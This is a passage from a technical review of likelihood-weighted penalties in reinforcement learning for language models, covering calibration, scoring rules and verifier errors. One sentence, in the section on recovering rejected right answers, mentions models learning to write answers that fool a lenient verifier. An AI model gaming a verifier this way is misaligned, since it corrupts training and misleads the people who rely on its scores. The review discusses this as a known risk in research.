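Xu and colleagues credit the extra 1.2 points to the properties that made them prefer softplus, but the gain may instead come from softplus's larger penalty. Softplus exceeds the other function by log(1 + e^−|c|), where c is the confidence shift. This difference is largest, at 0.69, when c is zero, and falls to 0.13 when c is 2 or −2. Softplus therefore adds most to the penalty on exploratory errors, which ACE is supposed to spare, and penalising those errors more may account for two-fifths of the improvement.

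The other three-fifths are harder to explain by the size of the penalty alone. If the average shift per token were around 0.04, ReLU would raise penalties by only 4%. In the sweep, raising the penalty for every error by about 7% gained just 0.6 points. Either the ReLU result contains a lot of noise, or the shifts in these experiments were larger than the length-normalised formula suggests. The paper's appendix mentions summed shifts, which would fit the second explanation. Reporting the average multiplier during training, and its spread, would show which explanation is right.

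### Tracking errors and entropy during training

To check that ACE worked as intended, Xu and colleagues generated 32 rollouts per held-out question from the two Qwen models every 25 steps. They measured the share of wrong rollouts with a positive shift and the average size of those shifts. Both were lower with ACE than with GRPO at every checkpoint.

A fall in the shifts of wrong rollouts confirms that the penalty works as intended, but it doesn't show that these errors caused the loss of variety. A larger uniform penalty would also make wrong rollouts less likely, and might reduce the shifts just as much. Tracking correct rollouts too would have helped. If their shifts fell by a similar amount, the simplest explanation would be that ACE keeps the whole model closer to its starting point.

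The second measurement was the entropy of the model's next-token predictions over the first 20 training steps, which dropped sharply under GRPO and more slowly under ACE. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the selective penalty preserves variety. However, if the reference model is the starting model, ACE is least selective during these early steps, because the shifts have had little time to diverge. In that case, the early difference in entropy must come mostly from larger penalties on all wrong answers.

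The learning rate may have exaggerated the collapse under GRPO. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B it was 0.00001, 20 times the rate for Qwen3-8B-Base and 10 times the rate for Llama. At a lower rate, GRPO might have lost less variety and left ACE less to recover.

### Controls that would isolate the weighting

Three controls would separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the total penalty. In the earlier example, a group has three wrong rollouts with shifts of 2, 0 and −3. If length is ignored, their ACE multipliers average 1.96.

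| Shift | ACE | Constant | Shuffled (one example) | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.13 | 1.96 | 1.69 | 1.05 |
| 0 | 1.69 | 1.96 | 1.05 | 1.69 |
| −3 | 1.05 | 1.96 | 3.13 | 3.13 |

All four columns have the same total. If the constant multiplier performed as well as ACE, larger penalties would explain the whole gain. Shuffling keeps the weights uneven but breaks their link to confidence, so it would show whether uneven weights help by themselves, perhaps by adding randomness. If growth in confidence marks the more harmful errors, the reversed weights should do worse than the shuffled ones.

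LENS needs slightly different controls, because subtracting the group mean turns a constant reward in a negative group into zero. Researchers could shuffle or reverse the centred rewards within each negative group. They could also compare LENS with a uniform penalty of the same average size, such as a scaled version of the one Nan and colleagues get from an imaginary right answer.

Neither Feng and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report any of these controls. The ACE appendices contain proofs, code, hyperparameters and the sweep over α, but no tests of constant, shuffled or reversed weights. The extra work probably doesn't explain the omission, since each control takes a few lines of code and one more set of training runs. *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026), which adapts GRPO to diffusion language models (models that produce text by refining it over several steps), includes two such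 tests. One reverses the method's weights while keeping their total before capping the same, and the other matches the overall size of the advantages to GRPO's. The original weights did better than the reversed ones.

### Redistributing a fixed penalty

SCARL comes closest to testing redistribution alone, because its weights average 1 over the wrong rollouts in each group. Ke and colleagues added it to four algorithms on four models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. SCARL raised average Pass@32 over five maths benchmarks in 14 of the 16 combinations, and the mean change across all 16 was a gain of 1.0 points. The best result was for Qwen3-4B-Base with DAPO, which rose from 67.1% to 69.5%, and the two exceptions each lost 0.2 points. If SCARL had no effect, 14 or more improvements out of 16 would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time.

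Variety was also higher with SCARL. Over the last ten steps with DAPO on that model, average entropy was 1.02 with SCARL and 0.50 without it. So redistributing the penalty can preserve variety without increasing the total, which lends some support to Xu and colleagues' account of ACE.

But SCARL also reweights right answers, giving larger rewards to the less likely ones, and this alone could keep a model's output varied. One of Ke and colleagues' ablations helps to separate the two parts, although they present it as a test of something else. They gave every rollout a weight based on one minus its relative confidence, whether it was right or wrong. Right answers then had exactly the same weights as in full SCARL. Wrong answers had almost equal weights, slightly smaller for the likelier ones. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the scores were:

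- 56.4% for the original algorithm, GSPO, a relative of GRPO
- 56.6% with the weights on right answers and nearly uniform penalties
- 57.1% with full SCARL

Heavier penalties on likely errors thus account for about half a point, which is more than the weights on right answers contributed. The noise may well be larger than either effect. Raising SCARL's temperature setting makes the weights more even, so the method approaches the original algorithm. Doubling the setting from 5 to 10 should therefore have brought the score closer to the original algorithm's 56.4%, but it fell to 54.7%. Unless mild weighting is worse than both strong weighting and none, differences of nearly two points can arise between runs by chance. Each score also comes from the best of 30 checkpoints, picked using the test benchmarks, which favours runs whose scores fluctuate more.

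Weighting by confidence doesn't always help. On Qwen3-4B-Base, Ke and colleagues tested three other methods that use the model's confidence or uncertainty. The best scored 67.0%, about the same as DAPO, and the other two scored 64.7% and 59.9%.

### A test with random weights

*Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) includes a random control for a method based on stated confidence. After each attempt, the model predicts whether its answer is right. Training then gives extra weight to rollouts where the prediction was wrong, both confident errors and right answers that the model doubted. One control gave the same total extra weight to randomly chosen rollouts, and another gave it to all rollouts with wrong answers.

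The table shows OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's average accuracy during training, over three runs, on science questions and tasks that require software tools.

| Rollouts with extra weight | Science questions | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0 | 57.7 |
| Random | 65.4 | 58.2 |
| All wrong ones | 65.1 | 58.1 |
| Wrongly predicted, weight 1.5 | 65.7 | 57.3 |
| Wrongly predicted, weight 2 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
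| Wrongly predicted, weight 3 | 65.8 | 58.2 |

Targeted weights added up to 2.8 points on the science questions, while random weights, used as a control, added 2.4. At the method's default setting of 2, random weights did better than targeted ones. So it made little difference to accuracy which rollouts got the extra weight. It mattered more for overconfidence, because targeted weights reduced the model's false predictions of success more than random weights did.

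The result doesn't transfer directly to LENS or ACE. A stated prediction can differ greatly from token likelihood, and the training method was a form of self-distillation, in which the model learns from the predictions it makes after seeing extra information about the task. Giving a wrong rollout more weight in this method makes the model learn more from that information, rather than penalising the rollout more heavily. Still, the result shows that a method can beat its baseline for reasons unrelated to its choice of rollouts. Zhang and colleagues also reported gains over GRPO in longer conversations, but without the random control.

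### Replications and other settings

As of December 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated LENS or ACE, or tested them against each other or against negative sample reinforcement. Ke and colleagues discuss ACE but leave it out of their comparison. The published figures can't replace a direct test because, although both methods were tried on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the experiments used different training questions, group sizes, sampling temperatures and test sets.

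The evidence for both methods also comes only from models with at most 8 billion parameters and from mathematics, where verifiers are unusually reliable. Results can differ in other subjects. In mathematics, Zhu and colleagues found that training on wrong answers alone had an advantage at large k. On science questions, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that training on only wrong or only right answers gave about the same Pass@1 as GRPO.

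Weighting whole rollouts is also an untested choice. *ACPO* (2026) concentrates the penalty on the confident tokens within a wrong rollout, because models tend to become less certain after their first mistake. If that pattern is general, a low average likelihood may partly reflect how much the model wrote after its first mistake, and LENS would penalise an early mistake less than a late one.

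## Whether the weighting improves calibration

Feng and colleagues call the modified rewards in LENS "calibrated", and Xu and colleagues present ACE as a correction for overconfidence, but neither paper measures calibration. The LENS results cover only accuracy and Pass@k, and the ACE measurements of entropy and confidence shift don't compare confidence with accuracy. Evidence on whether such penalties make a model's confidence more trustworthy or only reduce it has to come from theory and related methods.

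Lowering a model's confidence can improve its calibration without helping users tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gives ten answers, each with a confidence of 0.9, and six are right. Expected calibration error (ECE), a common measure, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups, weighted by group size. Here it is 0.3. If training lowers every confidence to 0.6, the ECE falls to 0, but a user still can't tell which six answers are right. Another model might give 0.9 to the six right answers and 0.1 to the four wrong ones. Its ECE is higher, at 0.1, but its confidence is far more useful.

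### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule grades a probability against what actually happened. It is proper if a forecaster who believes an answer is right with probability q gets the best expected score by stating q. Two standard examples, with p as the stated probability, are:

- The Brier score, (1 − p)² for a right answer and p² for a wrong one, where lower is better. Its expected value has the derivative 2(p − q), so it is smallest at p = q.
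- The log score, log p for a right answer and log(1 − p) for a wrong one, where higher is better. Its expected value has the derivative q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is also zero at p = q.

In the ten-answer example, the average Brier score is 0.33 when every confidence is 0.9, 0.24 when every confidence is 0.6, and 0.01 for the model that separates right from wrong. The Brier score therefore ranks the three cases sensibly, while ECE doesn't. The Brier and log scores differ most on wrong answers given with very high confidence. Raising the confidence of a wrong answer from 0.99 to 0.999 barely changes its Brier score but lowers its log score from −4.6 to −6.9.

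A simpler rule would add p for a right answer and subtract p for a wrong one. This rule isn't proper, because its expected score is p(2q − 1), which the model maximises by stating 1 whenever q is above one half and 0 whenever it is below.

### Where each penalty stops pushing

The same reasoning shows what a penalty does to a model's probabilities. Suppose a model gets many questions that it cannot tell apart, such as the birthplaces of obscure painters, and "Paris" is right for a share q of them. The model answers "Paris" with probability p and otherwise says "I don't know", which earns 0. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one costs w(p). The average push on the log-likelihood of "Paris", per time the model gives it, is then

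q − (1 − q) · w(p)

Training raises p while this quantity is positive and lowers p while it is negative, so p settles where the quantity is zero. The table gives that value of p for each penalty.

| Share right, q | w = p/(1 − p) | w = p | w = 1 (uniform) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |

The weight p/(1 − p) comes from the log score and is the LENS weight for a question with one right answer. Training with this weight settles where the model's probability, p, equals its accuracy, q.

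With a linear weight, p settles at q/(1 − q), which is too high, and reaches 1 once q is 0.5. The error comes from the reward for right answers, not from the penalty. If a right answer earned 1 − p instead of 1, the push on p would be q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p, and p would also settle at q with the linear weight. The Brier score gives these same rewards, apart from a common factor.

A uniform penalty has no balance point between 0 and 1. It pushes the model's probability of giving an answer towards 1 if the answer is right more often than not, and towards 0 otherwise, as the improper linear score does. With no penalty, the push is always upward.

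ACE does little better in this calculation. If the base penalty is 1, its weight is 1 + log(1 + p/p_ref), where p_ref is the reference model's probability. For an answer that is right 65% of the time, the balance point is 1.36 times p_ref, so the same accuracy leads to different confidence depending on the reference model's probability. The balance point is 0.68 if the reference model gave the answer half the time and 0.27 if it gave it a fifth of the time. After division by length, the weight stays near 1.69, so ACE behaves like a uniform penalty with a cut-off at 63% accuracy.

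#### What the practical version of LENS changes

This simplified calculation applies each reward directly, without subtracting a group mean, and treats an answer as a single choice with one probability. The actual training of LENS differs from it in several ways, most of which weaken the link to calibration.

The normalised likelihood in LENS isn't the model's probability of giving an answer. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the floor under D and the division by group size together limit the penalty to 1/16. With a penalty that small, training pushes the model towards any answer that is right more than one time in 17.

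In mixed groups, LENS also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, show that when a group contains only two different rewards, the result of this division doesn't depend on how far apart they are. If one rollout in four is right and the three wrong ones are equally likely, each wrong one gets a normalised reward of −0.58, whatever its likelihood. Calibration depends on the size of the penalty relative to the reward, which this step discards. Negative groups contain no right answers, so there LENS only evens out the likelihoods of wrong answers, regardless of how often each is right on similar questions.

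#### The cost of matching confidence to accuracy

A calibrated model that samples its answers is less accurate than an overconfident one. Suppose "Paris" is right for 70% of the painters and "Lyon" for the other 30%, and the model gives the two answers in those proportions. It is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, whereas always answering "Paris" would be right 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the model towards certainty because certainty maximises the accuracy of sampled answers.

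Greedy decoding avoids this problem because it picks "Paris" every time and leaves the probability of 0.7 available as a measure of confidence. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) suggest a similar approach, where training keeps the probabilities calibrated and a lower temperature sharpens the output when people use the model.

### Overconfidence after reinforcement learning

Training a base model to predict text calibrates it for the same reason that the log score is proper. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a base model's high-probability answers have too much total probability, scaling them all down by one factor, and the rest up to compensate, would improve its predictions, so training hasn't yet reached a minimum of the loss. The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make that adjustment. It also covers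 only one dividing line between likely and unlikely answers, so it guarantees less than a low ECE would.

Xie and colleagues argue that PPO, GRPO and DPO lack this protection. PPO and GRPO keep adding probability to any output with a positive advantage, however small, until the model is nearly certain. DPO rewards widening the gap between the probabilities of two answers, whether or not either probability is accurate.

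Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained in three ways on the same data from seven benchmarks to test whether the weighting improves calibration. For multiple-choice tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all the labels. For open-ended tasks, confidence came from asking the model whether its answer was correct and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

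| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning was clearly best on both measures of confidence. ECE fell under both GRPO and DPO, so the results don't support the abstract's claim that these methods made calibration worse. Only AUROC under DPO got worse. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so its calibration had little room to worsen. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which could explain nearly all of the drop under GRPO but only about two-thirds of it under DPO.

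The shape of the miscalibration is better evidence for their account. The starting model's confidence stayed near zero where its accuracy was low and jumped to nearly one once accuracy passed a certain level, which is the pattern a reward with no balance point between zero and one would produce. When this model looked up extra text only if its confidence was below a threshold, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the look-up rate only from 25% to 31%. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased it from 2% to 84%, because the model now had intermediate levels of confidence.

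The training data included the "Is this answer correct?" questions, so fine-tuning fitted the model's confidence directly to the right labels. The result supports training on a proper score, but it gives little evidence about whether penalising wrong answers in proportion to their likelihood would have the same effect.

### Penalties set by a stated threshold

Kalai and colleagues blame much of the overconfidence on tests that give no credit for "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers simply as right or wrong. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake costs t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is

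q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if q is above t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 for 0.9.

The formula looks like the LENS weight, but t comes from the instructions and p from the model, so the penalty is uniform across wrong answers to a given prompt. It can still produce well-calibrated decisions, because abstaining scores better than guessing when the model is unlikely to be right. Kalai and colleagues call the goal behavioural calibration, meaning that at each threshold the model should answer exactly when it is likely enough to be right. They proposed the rule for evaluations, not for training.

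#### Training with the threshold in the prompt

An earlier attempt to train one model on many thresholds failed, and the model's behaviour hardly changed with the threshold in the prompt. He et al. trace the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In a group with two wrong answers and two abstentions, the penalty for each wrong answer is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 at 0.9, but after the division each wrong answer's advantage is −1 in both cases.

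The RLEC method subtracts the group mean from each reward but doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. Penalties at high thresholds then become large enough to destabilise training, so RLEC multiplies all the rewards for a threshold p by (1 − p)^b, where b rises from 0 to 1 during training. This changes the size of the updates without changing when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

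RLEC computes no confidence score, so the model expresses its confidence only by answering or abstaining at a given threshold. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions, then tested it on eight benchmarks. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Accuracy would have stayed flat if the model had abstained at random, so it had learned something about which of its answers were likely to be wrong. Its 81% accuracy was still below the 90% requested. When the researchers restored the division by the standard deviation, the abstention rates at different thresholds were nearly the same.

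The skill didn't extend to SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions. Accuracy there fell short of the threshold by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 for ordinary RLVR.

He and colleagues also compared RLEC with RLCR, which trains a model to state a number for its confidence. The two methods rest on the same incentive. Suppose a model with confidence c answers whenever c exceeds the threshold p, and scores r − p each time it answers, where r is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its score is

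c · r − c²/2 = ½ · [ r − (c − r)² ]

This is half the reward that RLCR uses, which is a reward for being right minus a Brier penalty. In the tests, RLEC came closer than RLCR to the requested accuracy at both model sizes. On a score that also credits answering more questions, pooled over all the benchmarks, RLCR led with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 against 0.214) and RLEC led with the 30-billion-parameter model (0.261 against 0.236).

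### A Brier term on token probabilities

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, come closest to testing a likelihood-weighted penalty for its effect on calibration. They define confidence as the ordinary average of the answer's token probabilities, c, and set the rewards to

1 − 0.5 · (1 − c)² for a right answer, and −1 − 0.5 · c² for a wrong one

A wrong answer given with a confidence of 0.9 receives a penalty of 1.41, and one given with a confidence of 0.3 receives a penalty of 1.05. The reward for abstaining depends on how many of the other rollouts for the question were right. If one was right and five were wrong, the method estimates a 94% chance that the model's accuracy on that question is below one half, and the reward for abstaining is 0.44. If five were right and one was wrong, abstaining receives a penalty of 0.44.

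The formula contains a Brier score, but this doesn't make the reward a proper scoring rule. Training treats c as a fixed number, so the Brier term only adjusts how strongly each answer is encouraged or discouraged. In the painter example, with c equal to p and abstention worth 0, training pushes up an answer that is right 70% of the time and pushes down one that is right half the time, whatever the value of p. The Brier term is too small relative to the fixed rewards of 1 and −1 to create a useful balance point.

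The models answered questions from three datasets using five retrieved Wikipedia passages. Expected calibration error, measured only on the questions they answered, fell in all six combinations of model and dataset. Its average dropped by 30.8%, from 0.35 to 0.24, which is still large.

Abstention could account for much of this improvement. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 27% of the questions correctly and 37% incorrectly when its prompt allowed abstention. After CalibraRL, it answered 27% correctly and 12% incorrectly. The model became more trustworthy, since it dropped two-thirds of its errors and hardly any right answers. But accuracy on answered questions rose by 26 percentage points, while ECE fell by only 12.5. Declining questions it used to get wrong could have produced the whole fall in ECE, even if the model's confidence in its remaining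 answers never changed.

An ablation removed the Brier term and gave every wrong answer the same reward of −1. Accuracy on answered questions, averaged over the three datasets, fell from 68.7% to 67.3% for Llama and from 65.2% to 64.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The ablation's main results don't include ECE, so they don't show whether weighting errors by confidence improved calibration or whether the improvement came entirely from learning to abstain.

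## How likelihood weighting can fail

In one published experiment, a model trained with a likelihood-weighted penalty soon gave only wrong answers, all of which it rated very unlikely. This is the clearest demonstration that the weighting itself can make training fail. The other failures below are mostly inferred from the mathematics or from experiments with uniform penalties, and some may be minor.

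### A few errors can dominate the update

If a weight can grow without limit, one rollout can receive most of a group's penalty. Suppose ACE did not divide the confidence shift by length, and seven of a group's eight rollouts were wrong. Six of the wrong rollouts have a shift of zero and a multiplier of 1.69. The seventh is 1,000 tokens long, with a total shift of 40 and a multiplier of 41, so it receives 80% of the penalty. Outliers like this seem realistic, because Xu and colleagues saw wrong rollouts develop a heavy tail of large positive shifts during ordinary GRPO training. Dividing by length cuts the seventh rollout's share to 14.4%, close to the one-seventh it would receive under a uniform penalty.

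According to *Rewards as Labels*, GRPO already has a version of this problem. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, so the model drifts from the version that produced them. To correct for this, GRPO multiplies each token's update by a ratio ρ, the token's current probability divided by its probability at the time of sampling. A clipping rule is supposed to limit the effect of ρ, but for wrong rollouts it only stops the update once ρ falls below 0.8 and sets no upper limit. If a token in a wrong rollout has become more likely since sampling, its penalty therefore grows in proportion to ρ.

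The paper calls this "gradient domination", but its measurements show only a mild effect. About 0.34% of the tokens in wrong rollouts had a ratio above 1.2, and their average weight was 1.36, compared with 1.00 for the great majority. These tokens therefore carried about 0.46% of the total weight. Rare spikes could still do damage that doesn't show up in an average.

The proposed remedy gives wrong rollout k the weight

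(1/τ) · e^(s_k/τ) / (1 + Σ e^(s_j/τ))

where s is the rollout's average log-ratio per token and the sum runs over all the wrong rollouts in the group. No weight can exceed 1/τ, which is 2 at the default τ of 0.5. If a group has three wrong rollouts whose likelihoods haven't changed, each gets a weight of 0.5. If one of them then gains 0.2 in its average log-ratio, its weight rises to 0.66 and the others fall to 0.45. So the remedy still penalises growing errors more heavily, but within a limit.

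Xu and colleagues want to give more weight to errors that have gained likelihood, while *Rewards as Labels* aims to limit their influence. The two aims are compatible because the papers measure growth against different models. Suppose a wrong answer becomes 1% more likely at each of 200 updates, with fresh rollouts every time. *Rewards as Labels* treats it as ordinary because its likelihood has hardly changed since the last batch. But it is 7.3 times as likely as under the starting model, so ACE gives it a multiplier of 3.1 (ignoring length). A single method could amplify slow growth and cap sudden growth. ACE added to GRPO amplifies slow growth but doesn't cap sudden growth, because it multiplies its own weight by ρ, which has no upper limit for wrong rollouts.

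On six maths benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 52.6% with the bounded weights, 45.9% with DAPO and 51.9% with GSPO. The method also changes the weights on correct rollouts, so bounded penalties may not explain the gain. The evidence conflicts on how tight the bound should be. According to the text, a τ of 0.1, which raises the bound to 10, made the model collapse early, but the results table lists 52.3% for that setting. Perhaps the score comes from a checkpoint before the collapse.

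GRPO's clipping would not restrain the weights in LENS or ACE even if it had an upper limit, because it limits the probability ratio ρ but not the advantage, as Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*. On the first update after sampling, ρ is 1, so the advantage takes full effect. By the paper's formula, the only wrong rollout in a group of 16 gets an advantage of −3.87, and ACE's usual multiplier of 1.69 makes that −6.6.

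### Near-certain tokens and the unlikelihood loss

The unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), goes to infinity as p approaches 1. In low-precision arithmetic, a probability close enough to 1 rounds to 1, which makes the loss infinite. In *Negative Self-Distillation*, Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) warn that the gradients also explode on tokens the model is nearly certain of, such as punctuation.

The paper's appendix describes a milder problem. The push on a token's score equals p, the probability the model gives that token, so it never exceeds 1. But routine tokens have probabilities close to 1, so they get almost the largest possible push.

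The update can actually explode when one weight covers a whole rollout, because a very large weight then also applies to the uncertain tokens. Suppose 198 of a rollout's 200 tokens are certain and the other two each have a probability of 0.37. The normalised likelihood is 0.99, so the weight π̄/(1 − π̄) is about 100. In one step of size 1, this weight lowers the score of each uncertain token by 63, compared with 0.63 under a uniform penalty. The floor under D in LENS prevents this by keeping the weight at or below 1.

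Pei and colleagues have a model write a prompt that describes a bad habit, such as skipping a check, then train the model with a penalty on tokens that the prompt makes more likely. To avoid large updates on near-certain tokens, they pass the unlikelihood loss through a sigmoid, which turns it into 1/(2 − p). The table compares how strongly the two losses push on a token's score, leaving out the factor for how much the prompt raised the token's probability.

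| Token probability | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood loss | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Sigmoid version | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The sigmoid version pushes down hardest on tokens with a probability of two-thirds and has little effect on those with probabilities near 1. That makes sense if the near-certain tokens are mostly punctuation and stock phrases, as Pei and colleagues believe. But the wrong name in a short factual answer can also have a probability of 0.99, and the sigmoid version would barely reduce it. The method gains stability by no longer giving the most confident errors the largest penalties.

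The method raised average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks by 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 percentage points for Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The gains may not come from targeting real flaws, because the 4-billion-parameter model did nearly as well when an irrelevant Wikipedia passage replaced the careless prompt.

### Right answers that the verifier rejects

The model may well be confident in a right answer that the verifier rejects, because training rewards the same reasoning whenever the verifier accepts the result. Suppose a verifier rejects 100 answers. Five are right, each with a likelihood of 0.9, and 95 are wrong, each with a likelihood of 0.5. If p is the likelihood, the weight p/(1 − p) is 9 for each right answer and 1 for each wrong one, so the five right answers receive 45 of the 140 units of penalty, or 32%. Under a uniform penalty they would receive 5%.

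Real verifiers can be much worse than this. *TinyV* (2025) reports that 38.5% of the answers that Prime Verifier, a rule-based verifier, marked wrong on a large maths dataset were right. The main cause was ordinary language in the model's answer or the reference answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) says such verifiers rely on hand-written rules to decide when two answers are equivalent, and can fail on differences such as units. The table repeats the calculation with this higher rate and adds the practical LENS weight, assuming a D of 1.8 for every answer.

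| Share of rejected answers that are right | Share of penalty on right answers, uniform | With p/(1 − p) | With the LENS weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 32% | 12% |
| 38.5% | 38.5% | 85% | 62% |

ACE would leave the uniform shares almost unchanged, because its multipliers barely differ after division by length.

#### How much noise training can tolerate

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models what happens when a verifier makes mistakes in ordinary RLVR. The mistakes mainly slow learning as long as the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, but training makes the model worse if the reverse is true. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial verifier errors showed the same boundary.

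Likelihood weighting can move that boundary. Suppose the verifier accepts a fraction a of right answers and no wrong ones. An accepted answer scores 1, and a rejected one scores minus its weight, which is 9 for right answers and 1 for wrong ones, as before. A right answer then scores a − 9(1 − a) on average and a wrong one scores −1, so training favours the right answer only if a is above 0.8. Under a uniform penalty of 1, any a above zero is enough. The damage would be limited because the weight falls as the right answer becomes less likely, but training would still keep the model from settling on the right answer. LENS mostly avoids this in mixed groups, since dividing by the group size makes its penalties small compared with the reward for a right answer.

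Experiments on noisy training have given conflicting results about how much harm noise does, and they did not test likelihood weights. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes training on programming problems with different rates of artificial verifier error. The best average unit-test score was 0.892 when the verifier misjudged 5% of right and 5% of wrong solutions. The score was 0.896 when the verifier rejected half of the right solutions and accepted 5% of the wrong ones, and 0.781 when it misjudged half of the right and half of the wrong solutions. Nearly every setting was run only once, so small differences are weak evidence.

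*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for wrong labels in the training data. Five improved algorithms, including DAPO, did no better than GRPO on the same noisy data. On AIME problems, the models trained on noisy data showed signs of collapse after 400 steps, while the model trained on clean data kept improving. The findings may differ because random mistakes partly cancel over many rollouts, whereas a wrong reference answer penalises the right answer every time.

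Wrong reference answers are a particular risk for LENS. If the reference answer is wrong and the model never produces it, every group for that question is negative. GRPO learns nothing from these groups, so the wrong reference does no harm in this case. LENS trains on them and moves probability away from the most likely rollouts, which may be correct. Each update is weak, but it can recur whenever the question comes up.

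#### Finding the rejected right answers

TinyV adds a second check to a rule-based verifier to recover right answers that the rules rejected. But if the check is more lenient, a model can learn to write answers that fool it. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) cites evidence that rule-based checkers tend to fail through brittle parsing, and model-based judges through this kind of reward hacking. It also warns that a single error rate doesn't show which kinds of right answer a verifier rejects. To find them, the paper's audit rewrites answers without changing their meaning and checks whether the verifier still accepts them.

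Verifier errors are harder to correct for under likelihood weighting. Some methods correct a policy gradient for these errors using only the share of right answers that the verifier rejects. A likelihood-weighted penalty gives likely and unlikely answers different weights, so that share would have to be known separately for each. A simpler precaution is to have people or a stronger verifier check the most heavily penalised answers first, which can be identified from their weights.

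### Likelihood as a measure of belief

A model's likelihood for a text depends on the wording as well as the claim, so an awkwardly phrased right answer can have a low likelihood even if the model has no doubt about its content. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024) raised this objection in *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood*, before LENS and ACE existed. They used the model's attention, its internal weighting of earlier tokens, to give more weight to the tokens that matter. The new score predicted answer quality better than plain sequence likelihood did, but LENS and ACE count every token equally.

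Formulaic wording has the opposite effect. Suppose a wrong solution has 40 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.2, so its normalised likelihood is 0.82. Adding 60 tokens of boilerplate, each of which the model assigns a probability of 1, raises this to 0.92. LENS would increase the penalty, though the model is no more confident in the mathematics. Padding can therefore still change the penalty even though length normalisation removes the direct effect of length.

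A model can also express one wrong answer in many ways. Suppose it gives answer A in ten wordings, each with a probability of 8%, and answer B in a single wording with a probability of 15%. Under a uniform penalty, A receives 5.3 times as much total penalty as B. If the penalty for each wording is weighted by that wording's likelihood, A receives only 2.8 times as much. The weighting therefore shifts the penalty towards the less common error, the opposite of what it is meant to do.

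Measuring only the final answer's likelihood doesn't solve the problem for reasoning models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *ConfClip* that the reasoning has often settled the answer by the time the model writes it, so the final answer can have a probability close to 1 even if the model switched between several approaches first. They instead use the normalised likelihood of the whole response, which again depends on wording.

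Pei and colleagues' results show how hard it is to separate wording from content. They designed their filter to spare routine language, and it did so better than the two alternatives they tested. But it gave style tokens 2.6 to 3.5 times the average weight of task-related tokens.

Training rollouts already provide a more direct measure of how likely the model is to give a wrong answer. If 10 of 16 rollouts end in the same wrong answer, the estimated probability that the model gives that answer is 63%, however the rollouts are worded. This works best with short final answers that a program can match. But a uniform penalty on every wrong rollout already penalises frequent answers more in total, so weighting by frequency would count frequency twice.

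### Correct steps in wrong solutions

A penalty on a whole wrong solution also falls on its correct steps, and Ren's experiment with competition problems showed that this can hold back correct solutions. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) derives when this happens. A model predicts each token from an internal vector that represents the text so far. The more similar the vector at a point in a wrong solution is to one in a correct solution, the more penalising the wrong solution's token at that point can lower the correct solution's likelihood.

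Ren tested a uniform penalty, so the claim that likelihood weighting makes the harm worse is only an inference. If LENS penalises late mistakes more than early ones, as the pattern in *ACPO* suggests, it gives heavier penalties to solutions with more correct steps.

Negative groups can also cause this harm. Suppose the two most likely rollouts in such a group begin with the right method and the other two begin with a confused one. LENS then moves the model away from the right method.

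Checking individual steps would help, and Feng and colleagues list several methods that reward sound steps within wrong solutions. In their view, the main drawback is that judging steps takes a lot of labour and researchers have not yet found an accurate way to automate it.

### Becoming less predictable instead of more accurate

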